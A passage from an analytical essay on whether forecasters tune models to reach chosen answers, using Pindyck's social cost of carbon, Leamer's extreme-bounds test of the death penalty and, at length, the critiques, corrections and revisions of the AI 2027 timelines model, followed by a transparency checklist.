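of GDP in that year. Discounted over fifty years, this is 4.6% at a rate of 1% and 0.7% at a rate of 5%. The simpler model is therefore still sensitive to the discount rate, by a factor of seven, as Pindyck acknowledges. Its advantage is that readers can see this at once.

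Opponents of climate policy took up Pindyck's argument. The Institute for Energy Research, an American free-market group, claimed that an economist can produce nearly any social cost of carbon, and quoted his line about getting almost any result as support. Resources' *Estimating the Social Cost of Carbon* answered that Pindyck's criticisms were important but that not all of his conclusions followed, and that these opponents had misinterpreted them. Pindyck wrote that almost no economist doubts that burning carbon costs society more than it costs the person burning it. If the models are useless, the social cost of carbon is unknown, and that doesn't justify setting it at zero.

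Later official estimates, though only a rough test, suggest that Pindyck was right to think the discount rate matters more than the choice of model, but wrong to think the choice of model hardly matters. In 2021, the US government's established models gave $76 a ton at a discount rate of 2.5%. In 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency used new models of the climate and its damage, and got $120 at 2.5%, $190 at 2% and $340 at 1.5%. The new models raised the figure by more than half at the same rate, while lowering the rate by one percentage point nearly tripled it.

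His argument shows that a modeller could choose inputs to reach a desired figure, but not that any particular modeller did. The working group used a discount rate of 3% because all its members could accept it, and never called it correct. Anyone who suspects the group of aiming for $33 would need evidence beyond the existence of other defensible rates.

### Leamer and the deterrent effect of the death penalty

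Econometricians, who use statistics to test economic claims, have the same freedom when they choose which variables to include. Leamer (1983), in *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, described colleagues who fit perhaps thousands of models and report the ones they like. He proposed publishing the range of results that different starting beliefs would produce, and demonstrated this on the question of whether executions deter murder.

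Courts and legislators cared whether executions deter murder. In 1975 the economist Isaac Ehrlich claimed that each execution might prevent up to eight murders, and the US Supreme Court cited his paper in 1976 when it allowed the death penalty again. Leamer used data for 1950 from 44 states, which his student Walter McManus had gathered. An ordinary regression on all the variables gave an estimate of 13 murders deterred per execution, with a standard error of 7.

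Leamer then imagined five researchers with different theories of crime. Each marked some variables as important, which kept them in every regression, and the rest as doubtful. Leamer calculated the lowest and highest estimates each researcher could get by dropping the doubtful variables or combining them in any fixed proportions, a method he called extreme-bounds analysis. The table shows the results as murders prevented per execution, so a negative number means executions cause murders.

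| Researcher | Variables always kept | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right winger | Punishment | 0.9 | 22.6 |
| Rational maximiser | Punishment and economic conditions | 10.2 | 15.9 |
| Eye for an eye | Probability of execution | −1.9 | 28.7 |
| Bleeding heart | Economic conditions | −12.4 | 25.6 |
| Crime of passion | Economic and social conditions | −4.1 | 17.3 |

The first two researchers can truthfully report that executions deter murder whichever doubtful variables they drop, but the other three can't. Leamer concluded that any inference from these data was too fragile to believe.

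The labels are jokes, but the choices behind them are theoretical premises. Someone who thinks murderers weigh what they could gain against what they could lose has a reason, before seeing any estimate, to keep punishment and income in the equation. That differs from getting an estimate with the wrong sign and then looking for another variable to reverse it. Leamer advised asking beforehand what you would do about a wrong sign and, if a missing variable comes to mind, including it from the start.

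More data of the same kind wouldn't settle the argument. Leamer wrote the uncertainty of an estimate as the sum of two parts:

total variance = S + M

S is sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. M is the variance from possible bias, such as bias from an omitted variable. It stays the same however large the sample, and the data contain no information about its size. Leamer says that if a roomful of people measure a coin with rulers, bringing in three more roomfuls is a silly way to improve the result, and finding a micrometer would be better.

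Extreme bounds proved a very severe test. When Ross Levine and David Renelt applied a version of it to economic growth in 1992, they found few or no robust variables. Sala-i-Martin (1997), in *I Just Ran Four Million Regressions*, explained why. A variable fails this version if its effect changes sign or becomes statistically insignificant in even one regression, and he ran 30,856 regressions for each of 59 variables. All of them failed except the share of the population that is Confucian, which in practice identifies the fast-growing economies of East Asia. The test classed all the others as not robust, although some were significant in 99% of their regressions and others in less than 1%.

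Sala-i-Martin instead used the whole distribution of estimates, as specification curves later did, and gave more weight to regressions that fitted better. By this measure, 21 of the 59 variables had at least 95% of their distribution on one side of zero. He warned that the weights could mislead, because a regression may fit well for a bad reason, such as including a variable that growth causes.

Other econometricians objected to the bounds themselves. *What Will Take the Con out of Econometrics?* (1985) argued that they are as arbitrary as the selective reporting Leamer wanted to stop, and that they add nothing to ordinary F-tests, which check whether a group of variables improves the fit. Dropping doubtful variables moves an estimate a long way only if those variables help explain the data, in which case the researcher probably shouldn't drop them. Ehrlich and Zhiqiang Liu argued similarly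 in 1999 that a regression without the variables that theory requires gives a biased answer, so its disagreement with the full regression isn't evidence of fragility. These are good reasons not to treat every bound as a serious estimate, but they don't help when the researchers disagree about the theory, as Leamer's five do.

In other parts of economics, better research design did more than sensitivity analysis to resolve such disputes. *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics* (Angrist and Pischke, 2010) attributes some of the improvement since Leamer wrote to sensitivity analysis, but most of it to randomised trials and natural experiments. Angrist and Pischke argue that the main fault in Ehrlich's work was that he never found a source of variation in executions that was likely to reveal their effect on murder.

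Researchers still disagree about how the death penalty affects murder rates. *Facts or Ideology* (Gerritzen and Kirchgässner, 2013) describes how John Donohue and Justin Wolfers made a minor change to one study's variables, which changed its estimate from 18 lives saved per execution to 18 lives lost. The US National Research Council concluded in 2012 that existing research does not show whether capital punishment raises murder rates, lowers them or leaves them unchanged, and advised against using that research to make policy.

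Gerritzen and Kirchgässner also looked for what predicts a study's conclusion. Of the 102 studies they collected, 34 found a deterrent effect, 53 did not and 15 were undecided. The author's profession had a significant influence, with economists much more likely to report deterrence than legal scholars and other social scientists. Knowing only whether an author is an economist, one can classify about 80% of the decided studies correctly, compared with 61% by always guessing that a study found no effect. The type of data, the statistical method and the year of publication had no significant influence.

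This is stronger evidence that prior beliefs affect results than anything in the other three disputes, but it doesn't show that anyone cheated. Economists learn a theory in which people respond to incentives, and Leamer's rational maximiser, who holds that theory, finds deterrence in every permitted regression. McManus suggested in 1985 that researchers who can get contradictory results by respectable methods tend to choose the ones that match their convictions. A researcher could do that in good faith, and the published regression would look the same as if they had set out to prove the point.

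## Judging the charge that the answer was chosen first

The charge that a forecaster chose the answer first may mean any of four things. It may mean that the forecaster adjusted the inputs until the model gave the desired date, or that the equations lead to that date whatever the inputs are. It may mean that the forecaster could have defended many versions of the model and published one with a welcome result. Or it may mean only that the model expresses what the forecaster already believed, which the forecaster may freely admit. These claims differ in seriousness and in what would prove them, but critics often treat them as one.

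### What would show each claim

Evidence that a forecaster tuned a model comes from the record of how it was built, such as drafts, dated versions of the code, messages, and anything else that shows whether someone saw the results before settling on the inputs. Sensitivity tests can't supply this evidence because they examine only the finished model. Suppose two people use the small doubling model. One takes a doubling time of 3.5 months from METR's data for 2024 and 2025. The other wants the model to predict that AI will reach a one-month horizon by the end of 2027, divides the 33 months available by the 9.4 doublings needed, and also gets 3.5. Their models are identical, so every sweep, Sobol index and backcast will give the same results for both.

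A sensitivity test can still help show which inputs someone could have used to build in the answer, since nobody can tune a model with an input that barely affects the result. In the AI 2027 runs where doublings keep getting shorter, the starting horizon and the target have little effect, so tuning them is unlikely to explain the answer. Anyone tuning the model would have had to use the first doubling time, the rate at which doublings shrink, or the share of runs in which they shrink.

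Anyone can check whether the form of the equations forces the answer by using a wide enough sweep or some algebra, without knowing anything about the authors. The claim that it does is partly true for AI 2027. In the runs where doubling times shrink, the 45-month limit holds for any starting horizon and any target, but it changes with the initial doubling time and the rate of shrinkage. The other runs have no such limit.

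A critic who alleges selective publication has to show that other versions were defensible and that the forecaster preferred this one for its result. titotal's six curves show that other versions were possible. Evidence of preference could be a set of unpublished runs, or a published version that sits at one end of the range for no stated reason. titotal didn't claim to have such evidence, and wrote that there is nothing wrong with building a model on one narrow slice of the possibilities if the authors make that clear.

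Readers also select forecasts, since a forecast of superhuman AI in 2027 probably spreads further than one for 2033. The best-known forecasts would therefore lean towards early dates even if every forecaster were scrupulous. One commenter on titotal's critique asked whether the model's rigour mattered at all, since any alarm that went viral was welcome.

Another commenter thought formalising the team's beliefs was the whole purpose of the AI 2027 model, and called this "a feature, not a bug". A model of this kind shows readers what its authors think and lets them find the step they disagree with. But it isn't a second reason to believe the conclusion. Someone who hears that respected forecasters expect superhuman AI soon, and then hears that their model predicts it too, may have heard the same evidence twice.

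### What came first at AI 2027

The scenario came before the timelines model. Lifland says in the AXRP interview that he wrote a first draft of the scenario in early 2024, more than a year before publication. Its overall timing was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median at the time, 2027. METR hadn't yet published its time horizons. Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at most things other than long tasks, and that companies had not yet trained it much on those. He also thought every benchmark he could extrapolate would reach its maximum by 2027.

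The team acknowledges that it chose the scenario's date before making its timelines forecast. By the time it made the forecast, moving the scenario to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, so it made few changes. Lifland describes the timing forecasts as mainly "just an explanation of our reasoning".

This doesn't mean that they tuned the model to justify the scenario, in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that, with Lifland's inputs, the median was August 2027 in the simpler version and December 2028 in the version he preferred. After allowing for things outside the models, Lifland's own median was 2030 and Kokotajlo's was 2028. If they had tuned the model to justify March 2027, the version Lifland preferred would not have had a median 21 months later.

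The work also seems to have changed Lifland's mind. A year before publication, he expected broadly superhuman AI in the mid-2030s. After he had worked on the simple forecast, his median was about 2031. METR's data came out during the same period and may explain part of the change. Still, his view moved by several years while he was building the model, so the model can't simply be a record of what he thought at the start.

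The choice of year for the scenario is a better example of selection, since the authors kept 2027 even though their medians were later by the time they published. They defend the choice by saying that 2027 was the most likely single year. That can be true when the median is later, because a distribution with a long tail of late dates peaks before its median. They added a note explaining this to the website in November 2025.

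### Johnson's argument

Peter Johnson, who had shown how little the early dates depended on what AI could do, made the most careful version of the accusation. He said he wasn't alleging that anyone had hidden anything on purpose. He also thought intent was beside the point, because the inputs came from intuitions that readers can't inspect. His argument started instead from how the authors presented the result:

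1. Two parts of the model determine the headline date, namely the shrinking doublings and AI's help with research. No other input makes a meaningful contribution.
2. A forecaster who varied the inputs before publishing would have seen this.
3. Having seen it, a forecaster who wasn't already committed to a median around 2027 would have stressed it to readers.
4. AI 2027 left the shrinking doublings to a table and an appendix.

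It follows, if all four are true, that the authors were committed to the date beforehand.

The claim about the two parts is mostly right. With Lifland's median inputs, switching each of them on and off gives these dates for a superhuman coder:

| | AI speeds up research | AI gives no help |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 10% shorter | December 2026 | August 2028 |
| Constant doubling time | Mid-2028 | August 2031 |

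Together the two parts bring the date forward by more than four and a half years. They also weaken the effect of other inputs. Replacing Lifland's 10-year target with Jurkovic's 1.5 months brings the date forward by 28 months when both parts are switched off, but changes it by only about four months when both are on. Even with both on, raising the first doubling time from 4.5 months to 9 delays the date by about 19 months. Johnson was right that AI's current abilities and the abilities required of a superhuman coder contribute little to the early dates, but the first doubling time contributes a great deal.

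The charge is weakest in assuming that the authors had seen all this, because they hadn't tested the model systematically. Lifland told Johnson that a more rigorous model would have taken a lot longer, and the later reply describes the team working up to a deadline with many tasks unfinished.

Skipping the test is only weak evidence that a forecaster was committed to a date, because forecasters with no date to defend skip it too. In the review by Saltelli and Aleksankina's group, more than half of the highly cited papers had no global sensitivity analysis. Suppose that 80% of forecasters who are committed to a date would skip the test, and 60% of the others would. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a forecaster was committed should raise it only to 57% after learning that the forecaster skipped the test.

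Johnson's complaint about presentation is stronger, because a reader who saw only the headline date could not have known how much it depended on the trend continuing to speed up. Lifland said that he hadn't been trying to hide the shrinking doublings, and pointed out that a box on the website mentioned them. The box did make its date conditional on the trend continuing to speed up, but he accepted that the summary should perhaps have highlighted this possibility.

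Lifland also guessed that a more rigorous model would have led to similar conclusions about how plausible 2027 was. Someone can be that confident about an analysis they haven't done only if their belief rests largely on something else. His guess therefore supports the view that the model formalised a belief he already held, but it is little evidence that the model was tuned. The guess was about half right, since the corrected model still gave a serious chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 but no longer made it more likely than not.

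### Assumptions chosen for their results

titotal warned that a complicated model that doesn't justify its complications is in danger of "smuggling in the answer you want", possibly by accident. This is easiest to see when a model multiplies its inputs. If a forecaster raises each of three factors by 15%, which few readers would notice, the product rises by about half. With nine factors, it becomes three and a half times as large.

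However, titotal was writing about the benchmarks-and-gaps version of AI 2027, which mostly adds up times. Raising every term in a sum by 15% raises the total by 15%, however many terms there are. Each extra gap also makes the date later, which would have worked against authors who wanted 2027. This version's median was 16 months later than the simpler version's.

In *Chameleons* (2014), a paper on the misuse of theoretical models in finance and economics, Stanford finance professor Paul Pfleiderer calls the general problem theoretical cherry-picking. A modeller can nearly always find assumptions that produce a given result, so the existence of a model with that result shows very little. Pfleiderer would therefore compare the assumptions with what we know about the world before taking the conclusion seriously. He calls a model a chameleon if its supporters use its conclusions to guide policy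 but avoid this check by replying, when someone attacks the assumptions, that it is only a model.

AI 2027's shrinking doublings partly pass Pfleiderer's check, because the authors' main reason for them, the argument about infinite time horizons, has nothing to do with 2027. The 10% rate does worse, because Lifland chose it crudely. The authors say nobody should trust the model completely, but they still maintain that it is one reason to plan for the possibility of very capable AI arriving soon, so they don't disown its real-world implications as defenders of Pfleiderer's "chameleon" models do.

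Nostalgebraist, who had earlier accused Biological Anchors of restating its assumption about hardware, made a similar criticism of AI 2027. It concerned the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves its own software and so gets better at improving it. Nostalgebraist argued that if someone didn't already accept the arguments for an explosion, the model would give them no new reason to. Nostalgebraist also worried that some readers would feel unable to argue with pages of numbers and so be convinced, even though the document wasn't really meant to convince them.

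Lifland sympathised with the worry but denied that the model assumes an explosion. A substantial share of the runs don't contain one. In at least a tenth of them, superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at almost any mental task, arrives after 2100. He added that readers can enter their own best guesses and get less than a 50% chance of an explosion.

That answers the charge that the equations force an explosion. It doesn't fully answer nostalgebraist, because the authors' judgments determine how many runs contain an explosion. *The Limits to Growth* also included scenarios without a collapse, and they didn't reassure its critics. The offer to enter other inputs is fair, but it helps only readers whose disagreement is about one of the inputs.

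### A curve drawn to reach March 2027

The best evidence that the answer was chosen first is a graph on the AI 2027 website. Its smooth curve ran close to METR's time horizons and continued up to a superhuman coder in March 2027. Scott Alexander, who had rewritten the scenario to make it more engaging, and Kokotajlo both shared versions of the graph, and presented it as support for the forecast when OpenAI's newest models landed near the curve, though Kokotajlo added that it was "way too early to call". titotal then asked the authors about the curve and learned that the model hadn't produced it.

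One earlier clue was that the caption said each doubling was 15% easier than the last, but the model used 10%. Another was that the first version of the graph left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose horizons the authors considered too short to be meaningful. titotal objected that the graph included GPT-3.5, whose horizon was eight seconds, and that adding the two missing points made the fit look worse.

*Response to titotal's critique* explains that the authors drew a simplified curve and set it to reach a superhuman coder at roughly the right time for the scenario, using a target similar to Lifland's 10 years. The curve didn't include AI's help with research, and the larger percentage was a crude substitute for it.

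In the small doubling model, the forecast date depends on how much shorter each doubling is than the last. Suppose AI has a 15-minute horizon in March 2025 and the first doubling takes four months. If each doubling takes 15% less time than the last, AI reaches a 10-year horizon in 25 months, in April 2027. If each takes 10% less, AI gets there in 33 months, in December 2027.

Long after titotal's critique, the forecasters found that their code hadn't drawn the intended curve either. It was supposed to make each doubling of the time horizon 15% easier, but it made each doubling of the horizon's logarithm 15% easier. Doubling a number's logarithm squares the number, so a horizon of 15 minutes would become 225 minutes and then 50,625. The result also depends on the units. If the same 15 minutes is entered as a quarter of an hour, squaring it gives a sixteenth of an hour, which is less than four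 minutes.

The authors then compared the published curve with runs of the model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. The curve was at the edge of these runs, rising faster in 2025 and reaching a similar level at the start of 2027. The curve they had meant to draw also rose faster than the typical run, but it was well within the range.

They apologised for the bug and agreed that they should have used an actual model run or said more clearly that the curve wasn't one. Lifland had planned to replace the curve but ran out of time. They have since changed the text and published a version of the graph that includes model runs.

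The authors think titotal exaggerated the importance of the mistake. They argue that the mistake understated their case, because OpenAI's new results would have looked more impressive beside the model's typical run, which was lower in 2025. That seems right about the speed of progress. But a reader who saw new points landing on an upward-bending curve would probably have taken them as support for the bend. The authors now describe the results as minor evidence, mostly about speed.

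People often illustrate a scenario with a curve that ends at the scenario's date, which is fine as long as readers don't believe that a model produced the curve. If they do, they will count its agreement with the scenario as support. In this case the authors did adjust a curve to fit a date, but the simulations didn't use that curve, so the graph doesn't show that the authors adjusted the model.

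### Estimating inputs blind

A forecaster can guard against tuning by estimating the inputs without knowing what they imply. Lifland did this for the successor to the AI 2027 model when he compared the difficulty of short and long tasks. His answers, expressed as the ratio of each doubling to the one before, were 0.93 at shorter horizons and 0.7 at longer ones. He settled on a median of 0.92.

Although the estimates of the ratio were blind, the final choice wasn't. Lifland rejected 0.7 partly because it fitted the past badly and seemed too aggressive compared with other trends. In the small model, a ratio of 0.93 gives a wait of 32 months, 0.92 gives 31 and 0.7 gives 14. A forecaster looking for an early date could have used 0.7 and truthfully said that it came from a blind estimate. Lifland's rejection of 0.7 is better evidence against tuning than the blindness of the estimates.

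Forecasters who know the model's equations can often guess how an input will change the date, so it is hard for them to stay blind to the result. Estimating something less directly tied to the model helps, as Lifland did when he compared the difficulty of different jumps in task length. Debugging can also introduce bias, because people search harder for mistakes when a result surprises them. A colleague could reduce this risk by adding a secret number of months to every date until the code is final. Particle physicists sometimes use a similar method to hide the true value of a measurement from themselves while they work on the analysis.

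Some choices have no good reason behind them, even when they are made blind. In the discussion that Johnson started, one commenter described a forecaster who finds no argument that clearly favours a median of 40 over 50, or the reverse. The forecaster could easily pick the number that gives a preferred answer without noticing. The commenter recommended reporting the results for the whole range between the two numbers. In the small model, the choice between doubling times of four and five months moves the date by nine months.

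### Trying to get a different answer

Critics can also pick a rival answer and solve for the inputs that would produce it. The small model would give March 2035 if the doubling time were 12.8 months, nearly twice the seven months of METR's slowest trend. It would also give that date if the target were about 13,000 working years, or if each doubling took 24% longer than the one before.

Someone might expect AI to reach a one-month horizon in 2035 for an ordinary reason, such as a shortage of chips or money that stops progress for several years. The equation can't represent such a pause, so they could enter this view only by setting a target of 13,000 years, which few people would defend. If people can express a sensible view in a model only through an absurd number, the model's form favours one side, whether or not anyone intended it to.

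Letting opponents choose the inputs is better still. FutureSearch chose its own inputs for the original benchmarks-and-gaps model and got a much later date than Lifland and Jurkovic did. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model has a website where anyone can change the inputs. One user removed the assumption that doublings get easier and found that full automation of coding arrived only in 2042. The AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo made the same change to his own inputs and got 2034, or 2030 if he also used the recent doubling time of about four months.

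These dates are 12 years apart even though all three runs make doublings equally difficult. So people who use the model can get different dates, at least once they drop the shrinking doublings, and running it won't show which of them is right.

### Which way the errors ran

Forecasters who check their work only when they dislike the date it gives will leave in mistakes that favour the date they want, so the direction of later corrections may show which date that was. In the simpler version of the AI 2027 model, six of the corrections made in 2025 changed the median, and five of those moved it later. If each had been equally likely to move it either way, the chance of at least five moving it later would have been about 11%.

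The comparison with the December 2025 model points the same way. With median inputs and shrinking doublings, the date for a superhuman coder moved about five years later. The AI Futures Project lists four causes, all of which delay the date:

| Cause | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI gives less help with research before the superhuman coder arrives | About 2 years |
| New estimates of the inputs, mostly those for time horizons | About 1 year |
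| Slower growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year |
| Research also needs computing power for experiments | About 1 year |

A preference for early dates would explain this pattern, but there are more ordinary explanations. Critics who think a forecast is too early look for the mistakes that made it early. Modellers also leave out obstacles they haven't thought of, and most obstacles cause delay. Lifland expected this in April 2025, which is partly why his own median was later than either model's. The four causes overlap with the earlier corrections, so they aren't new evidence of the same habit.

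Cotra's largest error went in the opposite direction, and Yudkowsky joked about tunable parameters in that case too. Errors that fall mostly in one direction are a good reason to look for a bias, but they don't show whether it came from a wish for a particular answer, a habit of thought or a gap in knowledge.

### How the dates have moved

A forecaster attached to a date should be reluctant to change it, so the record of revisions is relevant to the charge. The AI Futures Project has also changed its milestones, and now uses the automated coder in place of the superhuman coder. An automated coder is an AI such that a leading company would give up all its human software engineers before it gave up using the AI for coding. The table gives the group's main forecasts since AI 2027.

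| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Kokotajlo 2028, Lifland 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo late 2029 |
| Spring 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028 |
| November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | All authors: probably 2027 |

Lifland's forecasts moved in the same directions. In December 2025, his model gave a date of late 2030, which he moved to mid-2032 to allow for the model's limitations. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's date forward by more than a year and Lifland's by a similar amount. In mid-2026, the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier again and said it was somewhat more confident than before.

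The change in November 2026 was larger than it looks in the table. Replacing the best researchers is harder than replacing programmers, and before *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance that the best researchers would be replaced before 2029.

The group has moved its forecasts in both directions, which counts against the idea that it is attached to one date. Kokotajlo's explanation of the December 2025 forecast also counts against it. He said he noticed that the new model clashed with his intuitions, decided that his intuitions were probably wrong, and mostly followed the model. Someone tuning a model to a belief would instead change the model to match the belief. The group also checked its scenario against events and reported that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted.

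Some revisions are weaker evidence than others. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he expected his next update to be towards earlier dates, partly because of private information. A forecaster who already knows which way the next revision will go should normally make it straight away. A few months later his forecast did move to earlier dates, at least partly as a delayed response to what he already knew.

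In the same post, Kokotajlo said he would expect AI sooner if AI companies' revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026, and later if it only doubled. Stating such conditions in advance is worth copying, because readers can then check whether the forecaster updates on the evidence as promised.

Forecasters may also follow the mood of the people around them. One reader of Alexander's review of Biological Anchors found it suspicious that forecasters' updates went the same way as general opinion. Revisions in both directions don't rule this out, since opinion can shift both ways too. Outsiders can only check whether the stated reasons justify the size of each change. This is difficult for November 2026 because the group's main evidence was an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company, which nobody can measure directly.

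The arrival of a superhuman coder in 2027 wouldn't show that the 2025 calculation was sound. The original model gave about a 55% chance of arrival by the end of that year, and the corrected model gave about 30%. An arrival by then would favour the original by almost two to one, even though its authors agree that it contained errors. Kokotajlo's guess from early 2024, which didn't use time horizons, would look just as good. A late arrival wouldn't show that anyone had tuned the model, either.

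## What to publish so that others can test a model

Peter Johnson and titotal found the faults in the AI 2027 model because its authors had published their code, inputs and reasons. A forecaster who offers only a date and a few paragraphs of argument gives critics much less to examine, and so escapes criticism that more open forecasters receive. Several items in the checklist below come from mistakes that outsiders could see only because the AI 2027 team was unusually open.

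### A checklist

1. Put all the equations in one place and define every symbol. Readers can find something like AI 2027's 45-month limit with a few lines of algebra, but only if they have the equation. When the AI Futures Project released its new model in December 2025, one outside researcher couldn't find the full set, because the website keeps many equations behind drop-down menus. The researcher had an AI compile them, found some terms still undefined, and understood the model properly only after an hour with its developers.

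2. Check that the code does what the write-up describes. Critics test the code, while most readers argue about the write-up. AI 2027's interpolation bug was a mismatch of this kind. Its write-up also had a case labelled "exponential" in which growth was superexponential once AI began helping with research. The best check is for someone who has read only the write-up to rebuild the main result.

3. Give every input a value, a range and a source, and say whether you had seen the result when you chose it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* does the last of these. Its authors write that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views and tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but that Lifland had seen the output of a simplified model before setting some of his.

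4. State the two or three assumptions that matter most in the summary, with the size of their effect, since many people read nothing else. After titotal's critique, Lifland considered adding a prominent warning that the AI 2027 forecast relied on judgment as well as trends. He hesitated because some readers might then dismiss the forecast altogether, and he admitted that this could be motivated reasoning. A specific sentence would avoid the problem: "If doublings don't get faster, the date is about a year and a half later."

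5. Test the form as well as the inputs. Report the result separately for each rival equation, along with a backcast. Otherwise, a long table of input sweeps can make a model look thoroughly tested when every run has used the same equation.

6. Keep a dated version history, leave old versions online, and report how much each change moved the result. Lifland apologised in 2025 for updating the AI 2027 forecast without announcing it. The AI Futures Project's April 2026 update was better, and listed the main changes with reasons. For example, Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The update gives the combined effect of the changes, so readers have to work out the parts themselves. This one removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at Kokotajlo's new doubling time of four months.

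7. Label each chart as model output or illustration. Otherwise readers may take an illustration for a result, as they did with AI 2027's hand-set curve.

8. Say where the model stops working. Epoch AI does this for GATE, its model of how AI automation affects the economy. It describes GATE's results as conditional forecasts, trusts the broad patterns more than the numbers, and warns that the calculation becomes unreliable for some ranges of inputs. Without such a warning, a tester who enters an extreme value can't tell a flaw in the theory from a numerical failure.

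### Sensitivity auditing

A model can satisfy the whole checklist and still answer the wrong question. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (2013), by Andrea Saltelli and three colleagues, proposes a broader check called sensitivity auditing. Sensitivity analysis takes a model as given, whereas auditing also examines why somebody built it, how they framed the question and who is using the answer.

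The paper sets out seven rules. The first is to check whether the mathematics is there for show. titotal's complaint that AI 2027 had too many inputs for 11 data points was partly of this kind. The second is to look for assumptions, especially ones that the modellers don't know they have made. The original AI 2027 model assumed that improvements in algorithms don't get harder to find, and the AI Futures Project says it hadn't realised it was assuming this.

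Rule three, on garbage in, garbage out, is about understating or exaggerating uncertainty for a purpose. A forecaster can narrow the input ranges to get a usable date, and an interested party can exaggerate doubt, as tobacco companies did about the harm from smoking. Under rule four, modellers should find the assumptions their results are sensitive to before publication, because critics will find them afterwards. Under rule five, a model should be transparent enough for outsiders to understand it and repeat its calculations.

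Rule six is to do the right sums as well as getting the sums right, which means the model should calculate what its users need to know. Even a flawless forecast of when AI will reach a one-month time horizon doesn't tell someone when AI will take over research, unless the two are closely linked. The last rule is to run a global analysis, which varies the inputs together, instead of varying a few of them one at a time, and to focus it on the question the model is supposed to answer.

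Saltelli and 21 co-authors wrote for a wider audience in *Five ways to ensure that models serve society*, a manifesto that *Nature* published in June 2020, when governments were relying on models of the Covid-19 pandemic. They asked modellers to mind their assumptions, hubris, framing, consequences and unknowns. Hubris, in their sense, includes adding detail without limit. Each new input brings its own uncertainty, so a more realistic model can give a less accurate answer. On consequences, they warned that a precise number can give people false confidence or crowd out other considerations. Minding the unknowns includes being willing to say that nobody knows the answer.

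These rules don't define what counts as passing, so a hostile auditor can always find another assumption to question and a friendly one can stop early. Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, cites the policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz's more general argument that science is badly suited to settling political disputes, because scientists who want to disagree can always find something else to test. Recht also cites Sheila Jasanoff, who argues that quantified forecasts hand decisions to technical experts and exclude other people. Although neither argument is about audits, an audit can also prolong a dispute, and it still excludes the public if only modellers carry it out. Saltelli's rules partly address Jasanoff's concern, because they treat purpose and framing as open to question.

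Recht complains that AI 2027 is a design document rather than a forecast, assembled from what engineers and executives say they want to build. An audit would at least raise the question of whether that description is accurate, which a sweep wouldn't. But companies often miss their targets, so even someone who accepts Recht's description needs a way to estimate whether and when these targets will be met.

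### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's successor to the AI 2027 model has three stages. In the first, AI gets better at programming until it becomes an automated coder. In the second, it comes to match the best people in research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. It is then a superhuman AI researcher, and a company no longer needs human researchers. In the third, AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence, although in some runs it stalls until more computing power arrives.

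The same equations apply throughout. The central ones, as the outside researcher summarised them, are

effective compute = training compute × S

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

dS/dt = S^(1 − β) × research effort

where S is the efficiency of the software. Experiment throughput depends on both coding labour and computing power, and neither can fully replace the other. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. In December 2025, Lifland's median for β was 0.315, which means that after S doubles, the same research effort makes it grow about 20% more slowly.

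Better AI also has better taste, which increases research effort. If taste doubles m times whenever effective compute doubles, and nothing else improves, the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(m − β). Each doubling of taste then takes

2^(β/m − 1)

times as long as the one before. When m is larger than β, the doublings get faster, and improvements in taste alone produce an intelligence explosion. Lifland's median for m was 0.248, which gives a ratio of 1.21, so each doubling takes about a fifth longer than the last. The tipping value is 0.315, 27% higher. The doublings got faster in 38% of the group's simulations.

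Small revisions can remove much of that margin. In August 2026, Lifland raised his estimate of how fast AI moves up the human range of research taste from 2.1 to 2.3. He also raised his estimate of how much more top researchers get from each experiment than typical researchers do, from 3.7 times to 4 times. If nothing else changed, these revisions would raise m by about 16% and lower the ratio to 1.07. The revisions relied on an evaluation by a new organisation, P-Zero Research. A reader who asked where to find the evaluation was told it wasn't public yet.

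The group also linked some of the inputs, so that in runs where AI improves quickly at coding, it tends to improve quickly at research taste too. The doublings speed up at least as sharply as in the median case of AI 2027 in 17% of all runs, and in 35% of the runs where a superhuman coder arrives in 2027. Kokotajlo isn't sure that an early arrival should go with a fast explosion, since a later explosion would start with far more computing power.

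### What people learned by changing the inputs

The model's website shows new dates about a second after a user changes an input. The outside researcher found that the predicted date for an automated coder was very sensitive to three inputs: the current doubling time, the time horizon an automated coder needs, and how much easier each doubling gets. The authors agree about the last two, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons.

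The researcher also noticed that if each doubling was as hard as the last, instead of 10% easier, the time from automated coder to superintelligence rose from 2.7 years to more than four. This was odd because time horizons were supposed to matter only before the automated coder. A member of the team suspected that the automated coder's later arrival was responsible, because computing power would be growing more slowly by then, and tested this by delaying the automated coder in two ways. Making each doubling only 1% easier than the last moved its arrival to January 2040, and raising the current doubling time to 9.5 months moved it to December 2039. In both cases, superintelligence followed four years and two months later, which fit this explanation. The developer then remembered that these inputs also affect how gradually AI automates coding, so the arrival date may not be the only cause.

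Such exchanges are a good argument for an adjustable model, but they test only one or two inputs at a time. The team already runs Monte Carlo simulations, and publishing Sobol indices or a similar ranking from those runs would show which inputs matter when all of them vary.

In August 2026, the group added two alternatives to time horizons. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. A simple version of the uplift method applies the small doubling model to the part of the uplift above 1:

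wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Anyone can test this version with a calculator. The table starts from Kokotajlo's median inputs and changes one at a time.

| Change | Wait (months) | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
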